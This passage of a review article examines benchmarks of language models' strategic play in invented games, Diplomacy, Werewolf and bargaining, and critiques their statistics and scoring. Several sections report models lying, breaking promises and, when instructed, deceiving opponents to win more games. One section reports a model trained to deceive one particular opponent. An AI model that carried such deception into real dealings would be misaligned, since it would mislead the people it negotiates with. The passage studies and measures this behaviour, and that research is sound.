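Across the ten models, the original ranking correlates at 0.95 with results on the six new games, and both correlate with LMArena at 0.72. Controlling for LMArena, the partial correlation is (0.95 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²) = 0.432 / 0.482, or 0.90, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.00. This was a later check; the test that Shadarevian and colleagues had fixed in advance used three of the new games and gave 0.98 (interval 0.76 to 1.00).

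The result shows that game scores reflect something that LMArena scores don't, but not that it is strategic ability. People's votes between chatbot answers are an imperfect measure of general capability. A single ability could produce the observed correlations, without a separate strategic trait, if it correlated at 0.975 with each game ranking and at 0.74 with LMArena. Multiplying these gives the observed 0.95 between the two game rankings and 0.72 between each of them and LMArena. Similarly, if someone controlled for the children's age using a stranger's guesses of how old they look, shoe size would still seem to predict vocabulary.

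The result also depends heavily on two models. GPT-6 Astra ranks first in both sets of games but fifth of the ten models on LMArena, while Claude Fable 5.1 ranks fifth in both sets but first on LMArena. If these two traded places on LMArena, the partial correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.70. A stronger test would control for scores on a broad set of exams in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and would include more models.

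### Ten familiar games

Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, has more models. Plomecka and colleagues' November 2026 results cover 39 models and 147,015 matches in ten games. Five are board games with nothing hidden (chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action). The others are poker, a board game with hidden stones called Dark Hex, bargaining over books, hats and basketballs, and two games for teams of two. Teammates are always copies of the same model, so no game tests whether a model can win the support of an ally with different aims.

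Fifteen researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. They skipped games they didn't know, which left only three ratings for Lines of Action. Plomecka and colleagues build a model's skill profile by averaging its results across the games separately for each skill, giving more weight to games that demand more of that skill.

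Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the first release, but they differ in ways that a single number does not reflect.

| Game | Planning | Uncertainty | Rank of Opus 5 | Rank of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 4.93 | 0.47 | 26 | 13 |
| Lines of Action | 4.67 | 1.00 | 6 | 11 |
| Four in a Row | 4.50 | 0.21 | 6 | 23 |
| Checkers | 4.40 | 0.20 | 6 | 27 |
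| Dots and Boxes | 4.00 | 0.25 | 7 | 18 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 4.14 | 30 | 12 |
| Poker (28 models) | 2.93 | 4.93 | 6 | 2 |

Plomecka and colleagues describe Opus 5 as stronger at planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol as stronger at handling uncertainty, social reasoning and language. In direct matches, Opus 5 won 54 of 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, while GPT-5.6 Sol won at poker and bargaining. But GPT-5.6 Sol also won all eight games of chess, which the raters considered the most demanding game for planning, so Opus 5's advantage in planning does not seem very general.

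The contrast in profiles may partly reflect each model's disposition to think harder about some games than others. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn in the four board games it won, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about twice as much in poker and bargaining.

Ten games are also too few to separate six skills. Across the ten games, the ratings for planning and spatial reasoning correlate at 0.90, and those for uncertainty and social reasoning correlate at 0.92. A model that is good at only one skill in either pair would look good at both.

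The ratings for the individual games allow a more direct check. Across the 39 models, rankings in chess correlate with rankings in bargaining at 0.62, almost as strongly as with rankings in checkers, at 0.66. Among the 28 models that played poker, bargaining correlates with chess at 0.50 and with poker at 0.39, even though the raters thought that poker and bargaining demand nearly the same social reasoning and that chess demands very little. With so few models, the differences between these correlations could easily be chance. Still, the games don't fall into a planning group and a social group as the six skills suggest. Performance in the ten games seems to reflect one common influence, along with a good deal that is specific to each game.

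### Errors that look like traits

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall Game Arena ranking. It came first in six of the nine games it played, second in two, and last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. The rating alone doesn't show whether the model is unusually bad at this game or ran into some limit of the software. A software limit is possible because the model produced about 46,000 tokens per turn in Dots and Boxes, more than twice as many as any other model.

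The software affects models' ratings in Game Arena. Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models after updating it, and the models' overall ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of models whose setup stayed the same changed by no more than 27 points.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit of their own four-game benchmark shows how much such errors can distort scores. A token limit like the one that turned Kimi K2's cut-off answers into default moves can even create a false trait. The limit affects, in every game, the models that reason at length, so their scores would move together for a reason unrelated to strategy.

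The first release also used the wrong benchmark for bluffing. It put the ideal bluffing rate for a player with a secret number of 1, 2 or 3 at 34%, a figure from a simplified game with different payoffs. In the game that the models played, catching a bluff earns 4 points and challenging a true claim loses 2, so a challenge breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff (4 × 1/3 = 2 × 2/3). In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players with a 1 claim 5 or 6, players with a 2 claim 3 or 4, and everyone else tells the truth. The ideal rate for players with a 1, 2 or 3 is therefore two thirds. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time, which is slightly cautious, though it would have looked reckless against the 34% benchmark.

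A bug in the analysis had also reversed Pechon-Elkins and Chun's original result on how wording affects bluffing. A third game, in which two players try to say the same word, always gave both players the same score, so it could not show that one model was better than another. Removing the invalid moves left the two researchers with too little data to estimate the correlation between traits that they had originally reported.

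None of this shows that the larger tournaments contain similar errors. In GENSTRAT, the software had to substitute a random move in at most 0.33% of any model's turns, and reruns with corrected rules moved no model by more than one place. But a claim about the number of traits depends on fairly small differences between correlations, so it is more fragile than a claim about which model is best.

### One trait or several

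The best evidence for a single trait is that a ranking from invented card games also held in a market and a negotiation. The lack of a clear second factor also supports a single trait, as does the finding that performance at chess predicts performance at bargaining almost as well as it predicts performance at checkers. It is less clear that this trait is specifically strategic. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks agree with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, as one would expect if a general factor affected results on most tests of language models. The same factor may explain the agreement between games.

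One argument for several traits is that some models' strengths recur across related games. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in GENSTRAT's new board game and third in its market, but only sixth to eighth in the three new card games. The bargaining experiment in which models understood the other side but gained no leverage from it is also hard to explain with one trait. A factor analysis can find only the traits that its games require. GENSTRAT's games have two players and no memory between deals, so it could not have detected a separate skill at building alliances or at learning an opponent's habits over months, even if such skills exist.

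The choice of models weakens both cases. Psychologists prefer to run factor analyses on hundreds of people, while GENSTRAT has 12 models, five of them from Google. Using the 50 games as the sample, as Shadarevian and colleagues do, helps to find patterns among the games, but it doesn't make the 12 models representative of models in general. The overlap in labs is the smaller problem, since two models from the same lab chose the same move no more often than other pairs did. The bigger problem is that the models differ mainly in how advanced they are. Developers improve most abilities from one generation to the next, so a sample of old and new models will show a general factor even if the abilities are unrelated, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together in a sample of children aged four to eighteen.

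Experiments could avoid this problem. Developers could train copies of one model on a single kind of game, such as poker, and test whether they also improve at bargaining and mathematics. Improvement at bargaining but not at mathematics would be much better evidence for a strategic trait than another correlation across a dozen models.

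## Diplomacy and other language games with many players

Researchers often use the board game Diplomacy to test alliance-building, because a player without allies seldom gets far. None of the tournaments described so far required a model to win over an ally with different aims.

### The rules

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the powers of Europe before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, each of which can maintain one army or fleet, and a player needs 18 of them to win. Each turn, the players negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Conflicts are settled without dice. As Every's article *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains, each unit has a strength of 1, each valid support from another unit adds 1, and the stronger side wins.

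Suppose a French army in Burgundy attacks Munich, where Germany has one army. The strengths are equal, so the attack fails. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack, the strengths are 2 against 1 and France takes Munich. So France has a reason to offer Italy something for its support, and Germany has a reason to offer more. Italy can promise to help both because no rule enforces promises, and France learns whether Italy kept its word only when everyone reveals their orders. Only one player can reach 18 centres, so allies also know that their interests will eventually diverge.

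In full-press Diplomacy, players can freely send private and public messages. No-press Diplomacy bans messages, so players have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

### Cicero

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), people long considered Diplomacy beyond the reach of AI because success depends on social coordination as much as on tactics. In 2022, Meta presented two programs that played it well, Diplodocus for the version without messages and Cicero for the full game. Cicero combined a planning program with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The planner used the board and the conversation to predict the other players' moves, then chose Cicero's own. The language model, trained on messages from human games, wrote messages to fit the plan.

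*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero played anonymously in an online league. Over 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) credits Cicero's wins mainly to tactics, though many people had taken its success at Diplomacy as proof that a machine could negotiate. Cicero consistently outplayed people in about two dozen games, but it was weak at deceiving and persuading them. A good result in full-press Diplomacy can therefore come from moving units well, so the win rate alone doesn't show how well a player builds alliances.

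### General models on the same board

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a scaffold that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. The scaffold describes the board in text, telling the model who holds each territory, which units are there, what borders it, and the shortest paths to the nearest foreign units and supply centres. The model also gets a list of possible orders, the recent moves, its private diary and its rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

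In the benchmark, the tested model always plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly weak open model, play the other powers. Each model plays 20 games, with three rounds of messages per turn, and the games stop in 1925. The score for one game is

Game Score = Y + C + W · (25 − V).

Y is the year France is eliminated, counted from 1900, or 25 if it survives. C is its number of supply centres at that point. W is 1 if France wins and 0 if it doesn't, and V is the year of the win. If France is eliminated in 1910, the score is 10. If it survives with 12 centres, the score is 25 + 12 = 37. If it wins by reaching 18 centres in 1915, the score is 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

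The twelve models in the published ranking averaged between 29.4 points (Gemma 3 12B) and 41.2 (o3). France starts with three centres, so a France that survived without gaining any would score 28. The formula also gives little credit for a late win. Winning in 1925 with 18 centres earns 43 points, one more than finishing that year with 17 centres and no win.

Duffy and colleagues report that these scores correlate at 0.651 with Chatbot Arena ratings, and they take this as a sign that the benchmark works. With twelve models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89. The correlation comes almost entirely from the four best Diplomacy players (o3, Kimi-K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini), which are all among the top five in the Arena. Among the other eight, it is close to zero, and Llama 3.3 70B outscored six models despite having the lowest Arena rating. So the scores could reflect something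 other than general capability, but they could also reflect noise or how well a model handles the game's notation.

The notation is an obstacle for the models, and the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid. Many models, especially small ones, also told more than half of their units to stay where they were, which rarely wins anything. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to demand attacks, the share of such orders from Mistral-Small fell from 59% to 24%, and Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning 3 of 10 games to 9 of 10. Even with so few games, chance alone would rarely produce a jump that large, so Devstral-Small was evidently able to win much more often than it did under the first prompt. The benchmark itself uses a plain prompt, so its ranking partly reflects which models attack without much prompting.

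The choice of opponents is another weakness. Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which Kimi-K2, as France, threatened an Italy played by Devstral-Small. Italy did everything France asked, and France invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi-K2, as Turkey against o3's Russia, gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended itself, and o3 eliminated it within about two game years. These are only two games, but a benchmark with six weak opponents can reward a model for bullying them and would never show whether it gives in to a stronger player.

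All the models in this benchmark are from 2025 or earlier, and Diplomacy results for newer ones seem to be scarce. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) tested a specially trained agent against opponents played by GPT-5.4. The agent did about as well as both Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model, and gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker open model from 2025, so the test hardly distinguished between those two models.

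### Play with and without messages

If Diplomacy mixes tactics and negotiation, one way to separate them is to have models play it both with and without messages. Allowing messages should help models that negotiate well relative to models that are good only at tactics.

Duffy and colleagues tried this with their two best players. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. With messages, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). They suspect that good relations with the other powers limited o3's score. Those powers rated o3 unusually favourably even when it had a large army, and o3 may have avoided taking territory from friendly powers.

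The data hardly support this explanation, though it is plausible. Messages changed the gap between the two models by 2.45 points, but the standard error of that change, estimated from the two p-values, is about 2.8 points. Twenty games per model are too few to show that messages made any difference to o3's lead.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, made the same comparison in games with four agents.

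| Model | Supply centres without messages | Supply centres with messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 17 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that intense social interaction disrupts the reasoning of models that otherwise plan well. But with messages, the success rate of o1's moves rose from 70% to 85%, and that of its attacks from 44% to 83%. Perhaps o1 instead agreed to so many truces that it had nobody left to attack. According to labels assigned by a language model, o1 sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, and the other players accepted 67% of its proposals, a higher share than for any other model. o1's rivals may also have used the messages to combine against the strongest player. The table has no margins of error, so some of these differences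 may be noise.

In a comparison like this, either all players can exchange messages or none can, so the results can't separate the benefit of a player's own negotiating from the harm done by other players' negotiating.

### A simpler game of conquest

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by barring only one player from talking. They designed a game based on Risk, with four players and 12 territories, because they wanted tactics to matter less than in Diplomacy. Each player has to conquer two regions but doesn't know which regions the others need, and sees only the territories it holds or borders. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. It can also send troops to strengthen an opponent, so it can keep a promise of help. As in Diplomacy, nothing enforces the deals.

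Agents drawn from a pool of six models won 22.2% of their games. When they could not negotiate but everyone else could, they won 12.3%. So being able to negotiate helps a good deal in this game, at least when all of a player's rivals can do it.

Forty students and staff from one university also played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and won 41.5% of them. From the same starting positions, the mixed agents won 22.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%. The best model in the pool therefore played about as well as people who had just learned the game, a much lower standard than that of the experienced players Cicero faced.

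The people bargained harder than the models. They accepted an offer without a counteroffer in 56% of their deals, compared with 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They promised to send troops in about one in 16 deals, compared with about one in two for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People kept 65% of their agreements, which is significantly lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 78% but not significantly different from the mixed agents' 70%. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable than the models, but this holds only for the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

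When O'Neill and colleagues then told the mixed agents to demand better terms, the agents won 30.9% of their games. Agents told to seek more troops from others also won 30.9%, and those told to deceive when necessary won 32.7%. As with Devstral-Small in Diplomacy, the win rate without such instructions had understated what the models could do, probably because developers train them to be agreeable. However, the gains came against other language models, and a person might stop trusting a deceitful agent sooner.

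### Looking inside the negotiations

Full games of Diplomacy are expensive to run and their results vary a lot, so Duffy and colleagues save a critical moment and replay only that turn, between 30 and 120 times. This uses about an eightieth of the text that full games would need. One experiment started in the spring of 1920, with Turkey alone against a hostile alliance. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over using one assigned tactic, and counted how often another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, although even lies succeeded only 11% of the time. The method is a cheap way to study one conversation under controlled conditions, but all the powers being persuaded were copies of Mistral-Small, and changing a rating did not commit them to any action. A stricter test would count how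 many of them then called off an attack.

Duffy and colleagues also used a language model to find the promises in four models' messages and check them against the next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. All four models mostly kept promises to stay neutral, but broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support someone or join an attack. Duffy and colleagues call these betrayals and interpret the pattern as a sign that the models understand strategic cost. Another explanation is that support orders are hard to write correctly. A model that promises support and then gets the notation wrong is counted as breaking its promise, so the betrayal rate includes mistakes as well as dishonesty.

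Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, started from human games instead. They used a language model to mark eight tactics in players' messages, including discussing concrete moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and paying compliments. All eight correlated positively with gaining supply centres in the same year, but even the strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was a weak 0.24. A statistical model based on the tactics correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

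These tactics may not themselves win centres, because players who write more use more of every tactic, and a player in a promising position may have more people to write to. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres, and the winners still used more of the tactics.

Given the same situations, language models used a different mix of tactics from people. Training the models on human messages brought their mix closer to the human one. Matching people more closely may not make a model a better negotiator, since most of the people in those games lost.

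### Negotiations that a computer can score

Another way to keep board tactics out of the result is to use a game without a board. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2024) had six language-model agents negotiate five issues in a building project. Each agent had secret point values for each option and a minimum total, which represented what it would get without a deal. A deal needed the agreement of at least five of the six agents, including two with a veto. In some games, one agent had instructions to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. GPT-3.5 mostly failed, and GPT-4 did better but still fell well short of what was possible.

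In a made-up example of such a game, a sports club, a residents' group and the council have to agree on how late the floodlights stay on and how many parking spaces to build. The club and the residents each need at least 60 points, and the council needs 50.

| Deal | Club | Residents | Council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lights until 10, 60 spaces | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Lights until 10, 20 spaces | 70 | 50 | 100 |
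| Lights until 8, 60 spaces | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Lights until 8, 20 spaces | 30 | 100 | 80 |

If all three must agree, only the third deal is possible, and the players have to find it without seeing each other's points. If two votes are enough, the council can join either side. The residents can offer the council a deal worth 80 points, so the club's best choice is to offer the second deal, which is worth 100 to the council and still 70 to the club. A club that never works out what the council wants may insist on 60 parking spaces and lose the council's vote.

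A computer can list every possible deal, so evaluators know exactly how much an agent missed. But someone has to fix the points in advance. Real residents might discover during the talks that they mind the noise more than the light, or bring in a lawyer, or suggest moving the pitch. An agent can get full marks without having such an idea. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* showed that finding out what others want is only part of the skill. *TradeWar* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents negotiate over trade, describes its scope as "bounded, non-predictive".

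### Werewolf and other hidden-role games

In social deduction games, some players secretly work against the rest. The best known is Werewolf, also called Mafia. Game Arena's version has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor, and four villagers with no special powers. The werewolves know each other and kill someone every night. Each night, the seer learns one player's identity and the doctor can protect someone. By day, everyone talks and votes to remove a suspect. The werewolves have to lie convincingly, and the seer has to share what it knows without becoming the next victim.

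*Werewolf Arena* (2024), an early benchmark for language models, gives three reasons for using such games. Nobody has to label answers by hand, new games can't leak into the training data, and the test gets harder as the players improve. But these games don't test the essential skill of choosing and keeping allies because, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, the rules assign the teams. Werewolf therefore tests how well players deceive others and detect deception, but it covers alliance-building only in the sense of getting one's own side to vote together.

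Win rates in Werewolf are hard to interpret because a good player can draw a weak role or bad teammates. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 31,472 games to calculate an equilibrium rating of the kind Liu and colleagues proposed, and split it by role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, with positive contributions in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the seer, perhaps because they drew suspicion when they shared what they knew.

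The same two Gemini models led the chess ranking but came sixth and eighth of ten in poker, even though poker, like Werewolf, involves hidden information and bluffing. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strategic play has many facets. Ten models and three games provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that bluffing in cards and bluffing in conversation may be different skills.

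A rating also doesn't show how a player won. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) therefore measures what listening models believe about the accused and the accuser before and after each accusation. Comparisons with people need a different design, because ratings from games between models don't place humans on the same scale, as *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out. Measures of lying are still tentative. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf in Chinese, warns that the earlier research behind its categories doesn't validate them as measures of deception by language models.

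Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, writes for Google DeepMind that Werewolf tests the same abilities that AI agents need to work with people and other agents in companies. But the game resembles that work only to a limited extent. Everyone in Werewolf knows that there are exactly two werewolves, what they want and when the game ends. A manager who suspects that a supplier is lying about a delay doesn't know whether anyone is lying. Accusing an honest supplier may also lose the company years of business, while a false accusation in Werewolf can lose a player one game at most.

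A training experiment gives better evidence of how far such skills carry over. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games. The model first imitated the turns of stronger models that had won, then learned from its own wins and losses. Against a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, its win rate rose from 33% to 81% in these games and from 39% to 54% in three hidden-role games it had never played. With further training, its win rate in the three new games fell back to 45%.

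The 54% was measured at the point in training when the model did best on the unseen games, so it overstates how well the method works. Ten shorter runs, each measured at its end instead of its best point, averaged 46%, compared with 40% after imitation alone. Some skill seems to carry over to similar games, but much less than the training results suggest.

A study by He and colleagues comes close to the training experiment that could show whether strategic ability is a separate trait. It tested models of three sizes on 17 games. Learning from wins and losses improved hidden-role play at every size and bargaining at two of the three, but made no significant difference in bluffing games or in the simple matrix games of game theory. The study didn't test mathematics, so general improvement could still explain the gain in bargaining.

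In the hidden-role games, the gains from the final stage of training also depended on which side the model played. When it played for the majority, which has to find the liars, its win rate rose by about 16 percentage points, both against Gemma and against Qwen3.8-27B, a model it had never played before. When it played the liars, its win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. It had apparently learned what would deceive Gemma, so a high rating for deception in a fixed pool of models may be a poor guide to how well an agent would deceive anyone else.

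## Bargaining between models, scored against a known best outcome

A game rating only compares players with one another. In a negotiation test, as in the floodlight example, evaluators can also compare each result with the best possible one.

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle has an offer of €80 from a dealer, and the buyer can get a similar one from a shop for €120. These alternatives are their BATNAs (best alternatives to a negotiated agreement), what each gets if the talks fail. The seller should refuse anything below €80 and the buyer anything above €120. Economists call these limits reservation prices and the range between them the zone of possible agreement. A party's surplus is what the deal gives it beyond its BATNA. At €105, the seller's surplus is 105 − 80 = €25 and the buyer's is 120 − 105 = €15. The total surplus is €40 at any price in the zone, so the seller has taken 62.5%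 of it (25/40). Negotiation researchers call taking a share of the surplus "value claiming".

A second issue can make the total larger. Delivering the bicycle would cost the seller €5 in petrol but save the buyer €20 on a van. With delivery included, the seller's limit rises to €85 and the buyer's to €140, so they have €55 to share. At a price of €115, the seller gains €30 and the buyer €25, and both do better than before. This is called value creation, and it works because each side gave way on the issue that mattered less to it, an exchange known as logrolling.

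The share of talks that end in a deal is a poor measure of either skill. A seller who always accepts €81 closes every deal but earns only €1 of the €40. If the dealer had offered €130, no price would suit both sides, so a good negotiator would walk away. The surplus a negotiator captures is a better measure, but it needs a standard of comparison, since €25 of the €40 may be a fine result against a stubborn buyer and a poor one against a desperate buyer. To set that standard, evaluators can calculate what two perfectly rational parties would agree on, or fix the opponent's behaviour and calculate the best reply to it.

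### Two rational parties as the yardstick

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) took the first approach. In its supply-chain problem, a seller makes goods for 30 a unit and a buyer resells them for 60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. An unsold unit loses 30 and a missed sale forgoes 30, so their joint profit is highest when the buyer orders the average demand. If the buyer orders 40 units when demand averages 80, their joint profit is about 1,200 instead of about 2,160.

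The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay multiplies each side's profit by its patience factor. A deal in round three is worth 0.9² = 81% of the same deal in round one to a side with a factor of 0.9, but only 16% to a side with a factor of 0.4.

A model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 shows why patience should affect the terms. Suppose two parties with factors δ₁ and δ₂ take turns proposing how to split a fixed sum. Each will accept an offer that is worth as much as waiting one round and making its own. Let x be the first party's share when it makes the offer, and y the second party's share when the second makes it. Then

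1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, so x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both factors are 0.9, the party that makes the first offer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53%. If its own factor drops to 0.4, it gets 0.1/0.64, or 16%. Rational parties settle in the first round, because waiting only shrinks the sum. In Liang and Xu's problem, the buyer's private knowledge of demand can delay the deal by a round, and the equilibrium takes 1.25 rounds on average.

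Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the core experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and earned 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit, before deductions for delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, and the delay lost them between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the patience factors.

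How much that loss matters depends on what a round represents. Three rounds between models can take seconds, and Liang and Xu present the deduction as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses. The deduction changes the ranking. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, earned 98.7% of the possible surplus without the deduction but 50.8% with it, the lowest of the nine models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, ranked first after the deduction, with 79.3%.

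The patience factors also accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of the surplus that the experimental conditions explained. This is partly to the credit of Liang and Xu's models, since a rational bargainer's share depends heavily on patience in Rubinstein's formula, and the experiment varied the factors widely. But an agent's patience is set in its prompt, so a firm in a hurry can tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. Anyone who compares two agents' shares without seeing their prompts may be measuring a difference in their patience instructions.

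The calculation behind that 90% leaves out which company made the model, which also mattered. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer took 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the three companies' best models met, Gemini 3 Pro took 67% as the buyer and 48% as the seller, while Qwen3-Max took only 27% as the seller. A single score for bargaining skill would not show how much these results depend on the role.

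More capable models were clearly better at creating value and avoiding blunders. The weakest third of the models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest third never did. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with people, concluded that better models do not negotiate better. Liang and Xu's results contradict this conclusion for creating value. Their results are easier to reconcile with it for claiming value, although more capable agents did get better prices in Project Deal, a marketplace trial among Anthropic's staff.

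### A counterpart with known rules

An equilibrium strategy isn't necessarily the best one against an opponent who makes mistakes, as GPT-6 Astra's bluffs against Llama in the card games showed. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the second approach. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, models haggle over a price with a program whose rules the researchers wrote.

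The program has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A formula sets its chance of accepting an offer based on the price, the program's urgency, the time left and the tested model's pattern of concessions. Other formulas decide when it walks away and what it offers next. GPT-5.2 then puts the decision into words but cannot change it. Because Zhang and colleagues know all the rules, they can work backwards from the last round to find the best strategy against the program.

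Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, and the models almost never closed a deal. The table shows some of the results for the other two thirds. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
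| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

With each offer, the simple rule moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit. It closed as many deals as any model, so it would have tied for first in a test that counted only deals. Even Claude Opus 4.6 earned only about 76% as much as the best strategy.

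TERMS-Bench also asks models what they believe about the program. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but came ninth in surplus, which fits the earlier finding that models can understand a counterpart without gaining an advantage from it. Claude Opus 4.7 could evidently use facts about the program but not probabilities. Giving it the correct probabilities for the program's hidden traits closed only 1% of its gap to the best strategy, while telling it the actual traits closed the whole gap.

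### Price bargaining and persuasion

Zhang and colleagues also switched off the program's messages for three models, so that they saw only its prices and decisions. The three models ranked in the same order as before. Without messages, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 70.6% of the surplus (67.0% with messages), Grok 4.20 earned 63.0% (58.8%) and GPT-4o-mini earned 21.6% (18.8%). Their scores were so far apart that only a large effect could have changed the order, so it is still unclear whether the full ranking of 13 models would stay the same without messages.

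All three did slightly better without the messages, though only Grok's gain in overall surplus was statistically significant. Consistent with this, all 13 models earned less from counterparts whose messages revealed their stance than from those with neutral messages, perhaps because friendliness led them to concede too much and pressure disrupted their bargaining.

TERMS-Bench measures how well a model sets prices and how easily the other side's tone throws it off. It cannot measure persuasion, because the program's formulas don't use anything the tested model writes. Its results therefore don't show that words are unimportant in a negotiation. Even in a test that claims to measure persuasion, a model could write pages of argument and its result could still come entirely from its offers. Designers could check by sending the same offers to the same counterpart with and without the model's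 arguments. If the results don't differ, the arguments had no effect. The test would also need a counterpart that words can sway.

Liang and Xu ran a similar test in which neither side could send messages. When GPT-5-mini bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so messages did affect the split. But because the test removed both sides' messages, we can't tell whether the sellers had been persuasive or the buyers had been giving too much away.

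### Firmness

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports no trade-off between share of the surplus and deal rate among five leading models, even though a negotiator who holds out for a better price risks losing the deal. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, in 15,000 negotiations overall. The model with the highest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. It opened far above its cost and then conceded gradually. The most accommodating model got the smallest share as a buyer and closed the fewest deals in that role.

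Opening high can work because the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit. If the bicycle seller asks for €115, then €100, then €90, an eager buyer may pay €115, and a buyer with a limit of €95 can still get the bicycle for €90. A seller who opens at €90 gets at most €90 from either buyer.

With only five models, firmness may simply have been correlated with general ability. In TERMS-Bench, GLM-5.1 also opened high and held firm. It closed every possible deal as a buyer but only 90% as a seller, so a firm negotiator can lose deals, at least against some counterparts.

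Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, and each stage of training improved one measure but worsened the other. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Further training by trial and error against a fixed opponent restored the deal rate but lost some of the surplus. This second stage gave the same reward for sensibly walking away as for accepting a deal at a loss, so the models learned to close deals.

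### A contest of prompts

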